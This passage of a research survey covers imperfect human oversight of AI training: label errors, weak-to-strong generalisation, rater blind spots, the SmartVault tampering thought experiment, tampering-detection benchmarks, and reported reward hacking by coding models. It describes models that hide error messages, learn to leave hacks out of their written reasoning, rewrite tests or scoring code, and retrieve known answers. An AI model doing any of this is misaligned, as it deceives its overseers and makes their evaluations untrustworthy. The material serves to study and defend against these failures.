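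The training data for these models included a correct solution to every problem alongside the wrong one. When Krestnikov made false-rule solutions outnumber correct ones by 60 to 40, models preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of comparisons. At 80 to 20, they preferred it in 90 per cent. By contrast, a reviewer who always misses a certain fault supplies no correct labels for it.

### How many mistakes honest training could survive

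In an appendix to their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues observe that learning the direct translator "in some sense" requires "zero systematic error", because the human simulator can copy any systematic error and achieve a lower loss. But if training favoured the direct translator when the data were perfect, it would also do so when the data were very slightly imperfect, an allowance they call a margin of error. For instance, if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, any error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable. If training took a billion examples, developers might want an error rate of one in a billion.

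The bit calculation gives a somewhat larger margin. Suppose the direct translator is 5,000 bits simpler than the human simulator and the developers collect a billion labels. Listing each systematic mistake as an exception then takes about 24 bits, so about 210 mistakes, or one in roughly 5 million labels, would cancel the direct translator's advantage.

Christiano and colleagues thought that careful developers could reach very low error rates, and they suggested four ways to help:

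- Penalise an answer only when a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative, so that arbitrary human choices of wording or emphasis do not count as errors.
- Train an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong, and drop the example if she becomes unsure.
- Find methods that learn from fewer examples, provided these do not themselves favour the human simulator.
- Look for the few labels that have the most influence on questions where the two reporters disagree, then check or discard them.

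Because these approaches seemed promising, they treated data errors as the lesser problem and spent most of the report on what training would favour if the data were perfect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, had put more weight on the errors. He expected that, for a sufficiently powerful AI, the best predictor of the labels would always include a model of the person who gave them. The disagreement depends partly on how many mistakes a careful second look would catch. A critic who mentions the century rule will probably prevent the calendar reviewer's error, but if nobody knows of a fault, the label stays wrong.

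### Which errors models copy

Models already copy label errors in ordinary benchmarks. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a large collection of scanned documents used to test classifiers. Correcting the test labels slightly raised most models' scores but lowered those of the two highest-scoring models by 0.2 and 0.3 points. Some of those two models' apparent accuracy had come from reproducing mistakes that the training and test labels shared. Retraining on corrected labels raised every retrained model's score by 2.2 to 2.8 points. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports a similar gain in deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Three standard systems improved by several points when a language model relabelled the human-annotated training data and nothing else changed.

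However, strong models do not copy all of their supervisors' mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model to stand in for a fallible human supervisor. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger student model on those labels. In one image test, the supervisor was right 56.6 per cent of the time, the student 64.2 per cent, and a student trained on correct labels 74.9 per cent. The first student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and the student trained on correct labels, or 42 per cent.

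On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model. In chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors but sometimes more than 40 per cent when the supervisor was nearly as strong as the student. In reward modelling, they usually recovered only about 10 per cent. Even recovering the whole gap in reward modelling would not have shown that the student had learned the reality concept, because the "correct" labels were themselves human preferences.

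In many cases, the students agreed with their supervisors at a higher rate than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors, though larger students copied fewer. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reviews several proposed reasons why students don't copy every error. The student may have greater capacity, its training may be more strongly regularized, or training may stop before it has learned the supervisor's errors. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) attributes the gains to knowledge the student acquired in pretraining, which the weak labels only bring out.

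If early stopping is part of the explanation, longer training should bring the errors back. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered a further 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment required correct labels. They expected plain training on unlimited data to end in perfect imitation, which fits the bit calculation. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical bounds on the student's error and advises against excessive training.

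Burns and colleagues also tried an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. For the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The method depends on the student already favouring the right answer. If the student favours a common human misconception, the extra term will reinforce it.

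The kind of error also matters. A small synthetic experiment by Burns and colleagues, which compared random noise with mistakes that the student could easily reproduce, suggests that students overcome errors better when the errors are hard to imitate. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result for linear learners, a simple class of models. The student inherits the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In their example, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 if their largest errors lie outside what the student can represent, and 6 if they don't. Li and Cai also show that developers cannot in general tell from unlabelled data whether weak labels will help or harm, so they need at least some correct labels.

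A student model may reproduce a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than those of a small supervisor model. Burns and colleagues warn that their students may have had no ready-made features for imitating a weak model's predictions, whereas future systems will probably represent human behaviour very well.

Later work has narrowed the gap, but models can still copy errors. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) notes that weak supervision usually recovers only part of the gap and that plain fine-tuning can overfit to the supervisor's errors. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes an attempt to learn which weak labels to trust, and cites evidence that confidently wrong labels can destabilise training when the distribution shifts.

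### Post-training with unreliable people

Most of these experiments used classification tasks and no human supervisors. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied a setup closer to how developers train chatbots. Small language models supervised larger ones on school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. The larger model first learned from the supervisor's sample answers and then, through direct preference optimisation, from the supervisor's choices between pairs of answers.

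Learning from the sample answers worked fairly well. In all four pairings of models and tasks, the larger model outperformed its supervisor, though it also learned some of the supervisor's errors and did much worse than a model trained on correct answers. The preference stage that followed added little or nothing, and sometimes made the model worse. It did improve the model when Ye and colleagues replaced the unreliable choices with correct ones.

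They trace the failure to a dilemma over how strongly to penalize the model for drifting from the starting model. When the penalty was weak, the model exploited mistakes in the supervisor's choices, but when it was strong, the model could not change enough to unlearn the errors it had picked up from the sample answers.

Their alternative uses the choices to repair the sample answers. They split the data in half, train a model on each half, and have each model write new answers for the half it has not seen. The supervisor compares the old and new answers, the preferred one stays in the data, and a fresh model trains on the result. This method beat preference training in all four pairings. It needed the supervisor's choices, even though they were unreliable, because performance fell when Ye and colleagues swapped in new answers without comparing them to the old ones.

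They also ran a version with people. Workers had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 sample answers, and workers then had up to a minute for each comparison. As before, repairing the data improved the model, which had 70 billion parameters, more than preference training did over two rounds. For more than 20 per cent of the questions, the workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better than the human one. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, had described a natural forest missing from maps. The model described a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and a worker chose that answer instead.

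Haste probably caused many of the errors in the sample answers, and a person comparing two answers could often see which was better. Ye and colleagues found that the results most resembled their simulations in which the sample answers were unreliable but the choices between answers were reliable. If the worker making the comparison had also believed that a random forest was a kind of woodland, the wrong answer could easily have stayed in the data.

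## Blind spots: facts that never reach the rater

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using judgments from people who watched videos of its attempts. Lang and Forré (2025) recount in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that the hand was sometimes only in front of the ball when the raters believed it was grasping it. The raters scored those attempts well, so training rewarded the wrong behaviour.

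A *blind spot* is a fact that matters to the outcome but makes no difference to what the rater observes. In some of the videos, one such fact was whether the fingers had closed on the ball. If a real grasp and a fake one look the same from the camera's angle, watching the video more closely will not help, though a second camera would. The calendar program's faulty leap-year check was not a blind spot, because it was on the reviewer's screen and a closer reading would have revealed it.

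Suppose one attempt succeeds and another fails, but the two look identical to the rater. Her considered verdict is the same for both, so she is wrong about exactly one of them, and that attempt is a divergent case.

### What training infers from a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes reinforcement learning from human feedback when raters see only part of what happens. In its model, a *state* is a full description of the AI's surroundings at one moment, and an episode is a sequence of states. Each state has a true reward, and the rewards in an episode add up to its *return*, G. The AI has access to the states, but the rater sees only an observation of each one, such as a camera image or a line in a log. Different episodes can produce the same observations.

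The rater knows that her view is partial and makes allowances for it. After seeing observations o, she assigns a probability B(s | o) to each episode s that might lie behind them. These probabilities form the *belief matrix* B, with a row for each set of observations and a column for each episode. She then values what she sees at the average return of the episodes she has in mind, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

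value of o = sum over all episodes s of B(s | o) × G(s)

When she compares two sets of observations, she chooses between them according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to these values.

If the rater saw everything, developers with unlimited data could recover G from her choices up to a constant, because the formula can be inverted to get the difference between two returns from the probability of a choice. Adding a constant to every return does not change which behaviour is best. Standard training inverts the formula even when the rater's view is partial. It then recovers a different quantity, G_obs, which assigns to each episode the value the rater places on what she saw of it. G_obs is a graded version of the appearance concept, just as G is a graded version of the reality concept.

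Lang and colleagues assume that the rater wants the right outcome, weighs the possibilities sensibly and is never confused by what she does see. They call this assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. They also show that direct preference optimisation has the same problem, because it too fits the raters' choices as well as possible.

The rater's comparisons include episodes where something went wrong out of her sight, and G does not fit her choices on those. So, as with learnable mistakes, training is not choosing between concepts that fit her choices equally well.

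### A hidden error

The paper's main example is an AI assistant that installs software while a rater reads the log. The assistant can add a short instruction to a command that makes the computer discard any error messages. In a simplified version there are three outcomes, and the rater believes that a clean log has a 90 per cent chance of being genuine:

| Outcome | True return | Log | Value to the rater |
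|---|---|---|---|
| Clean install | 1 | clean | 0.7 |
| Visible failure | −1 | shows an error | −1 |
| Hidden failure | −2 | clean | 0.7 |

A hidden failure is worse than a visible one because the user goes on to rely on software that isn't there. The rater would agree if she knew about the failure, but she sees only a clean log, which she values at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. By the Bradley–Terry formula, she will prefer a clean log to one with an error about 85 per cent of the time. Training therefore treats a hidden failure as 1.7 better than a visible one, when it is 1 worse.

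Making the rater more suspicious removes the incentive to hide errors only if she believes that at least two thirds of clean logs are fake. If she thinks a clean log is genuine with probability b, she values it at 3b − 2, which is above −1 whenever b is more than one third.

Now suppose that installation succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and compare an assistant that shows its errors with one that hides them:

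| | Shows errors | Hides errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average true return | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Average value to the rater | 0.02 | 0.7 |

Once the assistant hides every failure, only 60 per cent of clean logs are genuine, so the rater's estimate of 90 per cent is out of date. If she learns this and corrects her estimate, she will value a clean log at −0.2, its true average value. Yet the assistant still gets a higher rating by hiding failures, because she values a log with an error at −1.

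If she knew which assistant had written each log, she could value the first assistant's clean logs at 1 and the second's at −0.2, and her average scores would match the true returns. Lang and colleagues note that, more generally, a rater who knew the AI's exact policy and how its environment worked, and who reasoned perfectly, would score policies correctly on average even if she observed nothing. They regard such a rater as unrealistic because her feedback is supposed to help developers assess the policy.

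### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the rater's errors in both directions. The *overestimation error* of an episode is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Averaging these over everything a policy does gives two numbers for the policy, which they use to define two ways of going wrong relative to some better policy:

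- *Deceptive inflation* means that the average overestimation error is higher and the policy also looks better to the rater.
- *Overjustification* means that the average underestimation error is lower but the true return is lower too.

The assistant that hides its errors engages in deceptive inflation. The rater overestimates each hidden failure by 2.7, and hidden failures make up 40 per cent of this assistant's episodes, so she overestimates it by an average of 1.08 per episode. She never overestimates the assistant that shows its errors. Under the definition Lang and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a system is deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not it intends to mislead anyone.

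Overjustification is less obviously a fault, because it leaves the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student spending her whole weekly hour with her adviser explaining last week's work, when 15 minutes would have been enough. The adviser learns more about the work, but they waste 45 minutes they could have spent discussing what to do next.

Theorem 4.5 assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It compares a policy that is best by the true return but not by the rater's values with one that is best by the rater's values but not by the true return. Relative to the first policy, the second must show at least one of these two failures, deceptive inflation or overjustification.

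The reason is a piece of bookkeeping. For any policy,

average value to the rater − average true return = average overestimation − average underestimation

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the average value to the rater and lowers the true return, so the left side rises. The right side must rise by the same amount, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. For the two assistants, the left side rises from −0.18 to 0.9. Underestimation stays at 0.18 because the rater undervalues genuine clean installs by 0.3 in both cases, so the whole increase comes from overestimation.

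The theorem does not give the size of the loss, and it covers only policies that are exactly optimal for the rater's values. It also does not apply when the same policies are best by both standards, which might happen if every relevant fact left some trace in the log.

### Trusting raters and suspicious ones

In the full version of the example, the assistant first installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1, and a successful CUDA installation brings the total to 11. A visible failure is worth −4, and a hidden one is worth −5 if concealment is penalized by 1. If the log mentions only the drivers, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and discarded the error.

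If the rater thinks the probability that the assistant hid a failure is h, she values this log at 1 − 6h. That is higher than the −4 for a visible failure if h is below 5/6, or about 83%. So when CUDA is likely enough to work, training produces an assistant that hides its errors unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a log like this conceals one.

When CUDA has less than a one-in-three chance of working, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers. Lang and colleagues show that standard training cannot find this policy, however suspicious the rater is, as long as CUDA has some chance of working. Training instead leads the assistant to try CUDA, hiding any failure if the rater is trusting and leaving it visible if she is suspicious. Suppose the chance of success is 10 per cent and the rater is 90 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the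 rater estimates its value at −4.4. An open attempt is worth −2.5 on average, which she estimates correctly, so training favours it. The assistant gives up 3.5 points of real value to show that it has nothing to hide, which is overjustification.

A second example involves NumPy, a numerical computing library that normally leaves no message in the log when it installs successfully. The assistant can switch on detailed logging, but the rater dislikes long logs. If she takes a missing message to mean success, the assistant can get the best rating by not installing NumPy at all, since this leaves the same log without the risk of a visible error. If she is sceptical, it installs NumPy with the long log she didn't want.

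Lang and colleagues tested these predictions on a computer. They took the choice probabilities of a simulated rater for all 28 pairs of possible episodes, fitted a reward to each state and calculated the best policy. In the CUDA example, the assistant switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the predicted level of suspicion. In the NumPy example, the results matched the predictions in all but four settings. These tests confirm the calculations, but they used no human raters and only a few states, so they provide little evidence about how often the problem arises in practice.

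Lang and Forré mention another simulation, by Cloud and others (2024), in which the overseer couldn't tell whether the AI had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad). The AI learned to approach the ghost.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a judge penalises what it reads in that reasoning, anything the model leaves out becomes a blind spot for the judge. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case where Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning during training. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended. The model could avoid the penalty either by reward hacking less or by not mentioning it.

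Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures for the run, which was small and not part of any production model. During training, words connected with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

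If the 26 per cent is a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were about 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while open ones fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who relied on the vocabulary of the reasoning would have wrongly seen a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the fall, although one small run cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

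The penalty creates the same incentive whether a person or a program applies it, so the figures are best read as evidence of what models learn from a judge with a partial view, not as a measurement of human raters. The silent shortcuts were hidden only from a judge limited to the reasoning, because the solutions still showed signs of them.

### Correcting for what the rater believes

Standard training goes wrong partly because it assumes that the rater sees everything. Lang and colleagues propose dropping that assumption. If developers know what the rater observed and believed, they can look for returns that would explain her choices given those beliefs.

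In the simplified example, her value of 0.7 for a clean log no longer has to apply to every episode that produces one. Developers who know that she is 90 per cent sure such logs are genuine can write

0.9 × (value of a clean install) + 0.1 × (value of a hidden failure) = 0.7

This is one equation with two unknowns. The true values, 1 and −2, satisfy it, but so do others:

| Clean install | Hidden failure | Value of a clean log | Better to hide a failure than show it? |
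|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.7 | no |
| 2 | −11 | 0.7 | no |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | yes |
| 0 | 7 | 0.7 | yes |

More comparisons of the same logs would not help, because the two unknown values affect the rater's choices only through the 0.7. But the choice among the rows matters a great deal. An assistant trained on the last row would do best by making the installation fail and concealing the failure. Even the second row, which rightly discourages hiding, can lead to bad decisions. If leaving the computer alone is worth 0, an open attempt at installation is actually worth making only when its chance of success is above a half, but an assistant that values a clean install at 2 will try whenever the chance is above a third.

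Theorem 5.2 of Lang and colleagues (Friedl and colleagues have a different theorem with the same number) describes this leftover uncertainty in general. Suppose developers have unlimited comparisons and know the belief matrix exactly. They can still add to the true returns any set of changes that meets two conditions without altering a single choice probability. First, the changes must average out to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever she observes. Raising the value of a clean install by 1 and lowering that of a hidden failure by 9 does this, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, and it leads from the first row of the table to the second. Second, the changes must be ones that could come from rewards for individual states. In symbols, the possible changes are

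ker B ∩ im Γ

where ker B is the set of changes that B turns into zero, and im Γ is the set of returns obtainable by adding up rewards for states. Lang and colleagues call this set the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the rater's choices determine the true returns up to a constant.

The second condition can remove a lot of uncertainty. In the NumPy example, the rater cannot distinguish a silent success from no attempt, but the states involved in stopping early also occur in episodes that she can identify. Her choices about those episodes determine the value of stopping early, and the value of a silent success follows, so no ambiguity remains. Some ambiguity does remain in the CUDA example, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to discard errors. Her choices determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. Developers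 could end up with a very high reward for success with errors discarded, balanced by a low one for ordinary success, which would again encourage the assistant to hide errors.

Lang and colleagues tried the corrected method on both examples, with the same simulated rater:

| Example | Rater's belief | Standard training | Corrected training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success | 50% sure that silence hides a failure | hides errors | hides errors |
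| CUDA, 10% chance of success | 90% sure that silence hides a failure | tries CUDA openly | stops after the drivers (best) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 90% sure that silence means success | doesn't install NumPy | installs it with normal logging (best) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 10% sure that silence means success | installs it with a long log | installs it with normal logging (best) |

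Standard training never found the best policy, while corrected training found it in three of four settings. The theory explains only the two NumPy successes. Ambiguity remained in both CUDA settings, and Lang and colleagues attribute the one success there to luck. They also construct a case in which some of the returns compatible with the rater's choices lead to worse behaviour than ignoring her blind spots.

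Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity is zero, a sufficiently small error in the belief matrix used for the correction produces only a small error in the inferred returns. But even an approximate matrix is hard to get, because beliefs differ from one rater to another and nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of states in a complex environment.

### Beliefs about features

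Lang and Forré replace these unmanageable beliefs with beliefs about *features*, the higher-level properties that people care about. In their model, the true return of an episode is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the rater likes it. Her feedback is the same sum, computed from the features she believes are present. For the robot hand, one feature could be "the ball is in the hand". If the developers know that a rater mistook a hovering hand for a grasping one, they can credit her approval to grasping instead of hovering.

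Features also allow evidence from one observation to settle a question about another. Suppose the rater sees a second clean log, but the installation finished suspiciously quickly, so she thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that it is genuine. She values this log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. If a working installation and a hidden failure are features with the same value in both cases, the developers now have two equations for their two unknowns, and only 1 and −2 satisfy both. The developers can infer how she values hidden failures because her suspicion differed between the two logs, even though she hasn't identified any such failures.

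Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when no ambiguity remains. This happens, for example, when the rater's beliefs across everything she observes vary in as many independent directions as the features can. If she had been 90 per cent confident about every clean log, the second equation would have repeated the first.

Nobody has a full list of the features that people use, so Lang and Forré also relax the requirement that the developers' model be exact. The model only has to *cover* the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows. If it is also complete, developers can use it to infer the correct returns. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already contain features that simple linear formulas can translate into human ones. They call this proposal preliminary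 and leave the experiments to future work.

These methods need information that the labels don't contain. The first and last rows of the table fit the rater's choice between a clean log and an error equally well, and telling them apart requires knowing how her confidence varied from log to log. An error in that knowledge can do as much damage as an error in a label. If the developers wrongly assumed that she saw through every fake, they would conclude from her approval of hidden failures that she liked the failures.

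Lang and colleagues mention two alternatives to modelling the rater's beliefs. Developers could pay for a few evaluations in which the rater sees everything and combine them with many cheaper ones in which she doesn't. They could also let her ask the AI about what she cannot see, such as whether the installation really worked. But if the AI's answers are trained on her own judgement, training will reward a human simulator, which answers "yes" whenever the log is clean.

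## Tampering: altering the evidence the rater sees

*Tampering* is an action by the system that changes the evidence so that a sign that used to track the outcome no longer does. A blind spot, by contrast, can exist before the system does anything, as with the camera that never showed whether the robot hand's fingers were touching the ball. If the robot had held a photograph of a successful grasp in front of the lens, it would have tampered with the video. The assistant that discarded error messages did something similar, because the absence of an error had been a fairly good sign of success until then.

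Tampering can be harder to remedy than a blind spot. Developers can find a blind spot by asking what the camera has never shown, and a second camera may remove it. But tampering can spoil evidence that has always been reliable, and the system may be able to tamper with the second camera too.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues built their 2021 report around a thought experiment about tampering. The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond, with many sensors and many devices that can act on the room. Its owner can watch through a camera, but she doesn't know how to combine the devices to stop a skilled robber, so she has an AI operate them.

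The AI has a predictor that forecasts the video each possible sequence of actions would produce. People judge some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The AI then searches through many action sequences for one whose predicted video should look good to people, and carries it out.

People can follow some of the plans from start to finish, but many are far too complicated, so they judge those by how the video ends. Suppose the search turns up three plans:

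| Plan | Diamond at the end | Camera image at the end | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the door too late | with the robber | empty pedestal | bad |
| Trap the robber by a long series of actions | on the pedestal | diamond on the pedestal | good |
| Let the robber leave a glass copy, by another long series | with the robber | diamond on the pedestal | good |

The second and third plans get the same rating, so the search does not favor the one that works. It will choose the third if that plan is easier to find, or if the image of a copy on a pedestal is slightly more certain than the image of a diamond that someone is trying to steal.

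Christiano and colleagues chose an outcome that is hard to dispute. If a robber steals the diamond and leaves a fake in its place, the diamond is gone. They set aside stranger cases, such as a thief who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years.

### What the predictor has to represent

To predict the video for the third plan correctly, the predictor must account for the copy that will be on the pedestal after the robber leaves. Otherwise, it would predict an empty pedestal. Christiano and colleagues conclude that if a predictor correctly expects a reassuring image because of tampering, it must represent the tampering somewhere internally. An honest "no" to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would let the owner reject the plan without understanding it.

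Training the reporter to give that answer is difficult. Developers can collect reliable answers while a weak AI runs the vault, because any tampering it attempts will be obvious. But a human simulator also gets all those questions right. When asked about the glass copy, it answers "yes", as a viewer of the video would. The owner then has a reassuring video and a reassuring answer, but the answer is computed from the video and adds no information, so a search that relies on both will still accept the plan.

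The claim that the predictor must represent the tampering is less certain for real networks than for the idealized model in the thought experiment. A network might learn that plans of a certain kind end with a diamond on camera, without keeping track of where the diamond is. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) hope that predicting the evidence requires working out the truth first, but they know of no simple test to confirm it. They give the example of a model that predicts whether a program will pass its tests. The model could examine only the lines of code that each test runs and never work out whether the whole program is correct, in which case there would be no hidden knowledge to extract.

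### A benchmark with a diamond in it

Roger and colleagues turned the thought experiment into four datasets for comparing ways to detect tampering. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements of the outcome instead of a human judgement. These measurements pose the same problem if a system can alter them, because "the outcome is good" and "every measurement indicates that the outcome is good" can agree on all the examples whose true outcome the developers know.

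Each dataset has a *trusted set*, where every measurement matches the truth, and a wider *untrusted set*, where some don't. An untrusted example with only positive measurements is a *real positive* if the outcome is good and a *fake positive* if it is bad. A detection method may use each example's text, its measurements and which set it belongs to, but it never receives the true outcome for an untrusted example.

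| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there after some code has run? | shine, hardness and printed contents of the vault | code built only from simple actions |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in the story reach its profit target? | what an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transactions | stories in very simple language |
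| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | three features that an edited version should have if it does | texts with a restricted set of conditions and edits |
| Function correctness | Is a short program correct? | results of 5 to 10 tests | programs of four lines or fewer |

In the vault dataset, a Python list holds a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and then three commands check the list. The first tests whether the shiniest object has a shine of 5, the second whether the hardest has a hardness of 5, and the third whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond".

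In one real positive, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list and the robber takes the last item, which is the glass. In one fake positive, the protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list. It also replaces the function that reports shine with one that always returns 5, and the function that prints the contents with one that always prints a diamond. The robber again takes the last item, which is now the diamond. All three measurements are positive even though the vault contains a rock instead of the diamond.

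Each version of this dataset has 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10 per cent are fake positives and 40 per cent real positives. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the examples instead of training an AI to tamper. In the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the "true" outcome, so the story dataset tests whether a method can recover one of GPT-4's judgements when its other judgements conflict with it.

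### How well the detectors did

The score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. For a ceiling, Roger and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal state, on the true outcomes. They also had simple baselines, such as training a model only on the trusted set or treating the measurements as correct everywhere. Their four main techniques all start from a model that has learned to predict the measurements:

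- The *tampering probe* learns to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests a botched attempt at tampering, and the hope is that successful attempts look similar inside the model.
- The *dirtiness probe* learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fake positives look stranger than real ones.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the information about whether all the measurements are positive from the model's internal state, then trains a probe on the trusted set using what is left.
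- *Exclusion fine-tuning* trains the model's overall verdict on everything except untrusted examples with only positive measurements, so that the verdict has less reason to depend on signs of successful tampering.

On the vault code, all four methods beat the baselines. The tampering probe scored 0.93 in one of the paper's analyses, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Concept erasure averaged somewhat higher than exclusion fine-tuning. The paper describes the gap between these results and the ceiling as small in one place and large in another.

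The stories were harder. The tampering probe came closest to the ceiling, which was almost perfect, but still scored well below it. The dirtiness probe and concept erasure did somewhat worse. Exclusion fine-tuning and the baselines failed, and some methods scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate fake positives above real ones. On text properties, the tampering probe clearly beat the baselines but again fell well short of the ceiling. On function correctness, no technique beat the simplest baselines.

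One possible reason for the last two results is that disagreement between measurements is weaker evidence of tampering in those datasets. A faulty program that doesn't tamper with the tests will often pass some and fail others, so a probe trained on disagreement may learn to recognise ordinary bugs.

The best technique, the tampering probe, stopped working on another variant of the stories, in which Roger and colleagues added a passage stating whether the auditor's measurements would disagree and whether she would find evidence of tampering. They suggest that the probe learned "would the overseer find evidence of tampering?" instead of "is there any tampering?". All the tampering in the probe's training examples had left evidence, so the two questions had the same answers there and the labels could not distinguish them, which is the kind of problem the probe was meant to solve. The failure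 was avoidable, since some versions that trained an entire model on the same task, instead of a probe, scored between 0.90 and 0.95. But the researchers could tell which versions had worked only because they had kept the true outcomes.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, used the vault code and the stories again to test a method that ignores the untrusted measurements. It trains two classifiers that both fit the trusted examples but confidently disagree on some untrusted ones. In these datasets the AI tampers only when the true outcome is bad, so where the two disagree, the developers want the classifier that outputs "no". This method scored within one percentage point of the tampering probe on the vault code and well above the baselines on the stories. The tampering probe still did best, with 0.985 on the vault code and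 0.961 on the stories. Daniels and colleagues give its earlier scores as 0.95 and 0.86, but they warn against comparing the two sets of results directly, because small differences in training may explain the gap.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines a more ambitious approach for the SmartVault, which is to ask why the evidence looks good. Developers would first use cases without tampering to find what inside the predictor normally explains videos in which the diamond appears safe. They would then check whether the same explanation applied to each new plan, since a real diamond and a glass copy might produce the same image for different reasons. The proposal leaves open how to find such explanations in a large network. Exclusion fine-tuning is only a crude attempt to use the same idea.

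### Coding models that pass tests without solving the task

None of the models in the benchmark had altered any evidence themselves, but coding models have since done so. NIST, the US standards institute, quotes a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR saw models try, often successfully, to raise their scores in tests of software and AI research skills by changing the tests or the scoring code. Other models found an existing answer that the scoring software used to check theirs.

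For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR first looked for such cases in runs with high scores. It then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. It found far more cases this way, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced a high score.

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces METR's rates for several versions of a prompt:

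| Instruction to the model | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |

Asking the model not to cheat therefore made little difference. Rogero also cites a 2026 METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts at one set of programming tasks, trying various ways to get the grading material. These rates come from evaluations and don't show how often models cheat in everyday use. The research group Transluce searched transcripts of real coding sessions for models that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. According to Rogero, it found both often but rated the behaviour as severe in only about 2 per cent of the transcripts.

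These cases differ in what they do to the evidence. A model that rewrites a test has tampered with it, much as the protector's code replaced the function that reported shine. A model that writes the expected answers into its program leaves the test alone and exploits a blind spot, the inputs that the test doesn't try. A model that copies a known solution may produce a program that works. Rogero reports that the software company Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, and that the reviewing model judged that 63 per cent of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known answer. If a model retrieved its answer, a passed test would be misleading evidence of its ability, although it might still be good evidence that the program works.

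The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Of the studies Rogero reviews, two found that they generally do, each with one family of models as an exception, and a third found the opposite.

### Would more sensors solve the problem?

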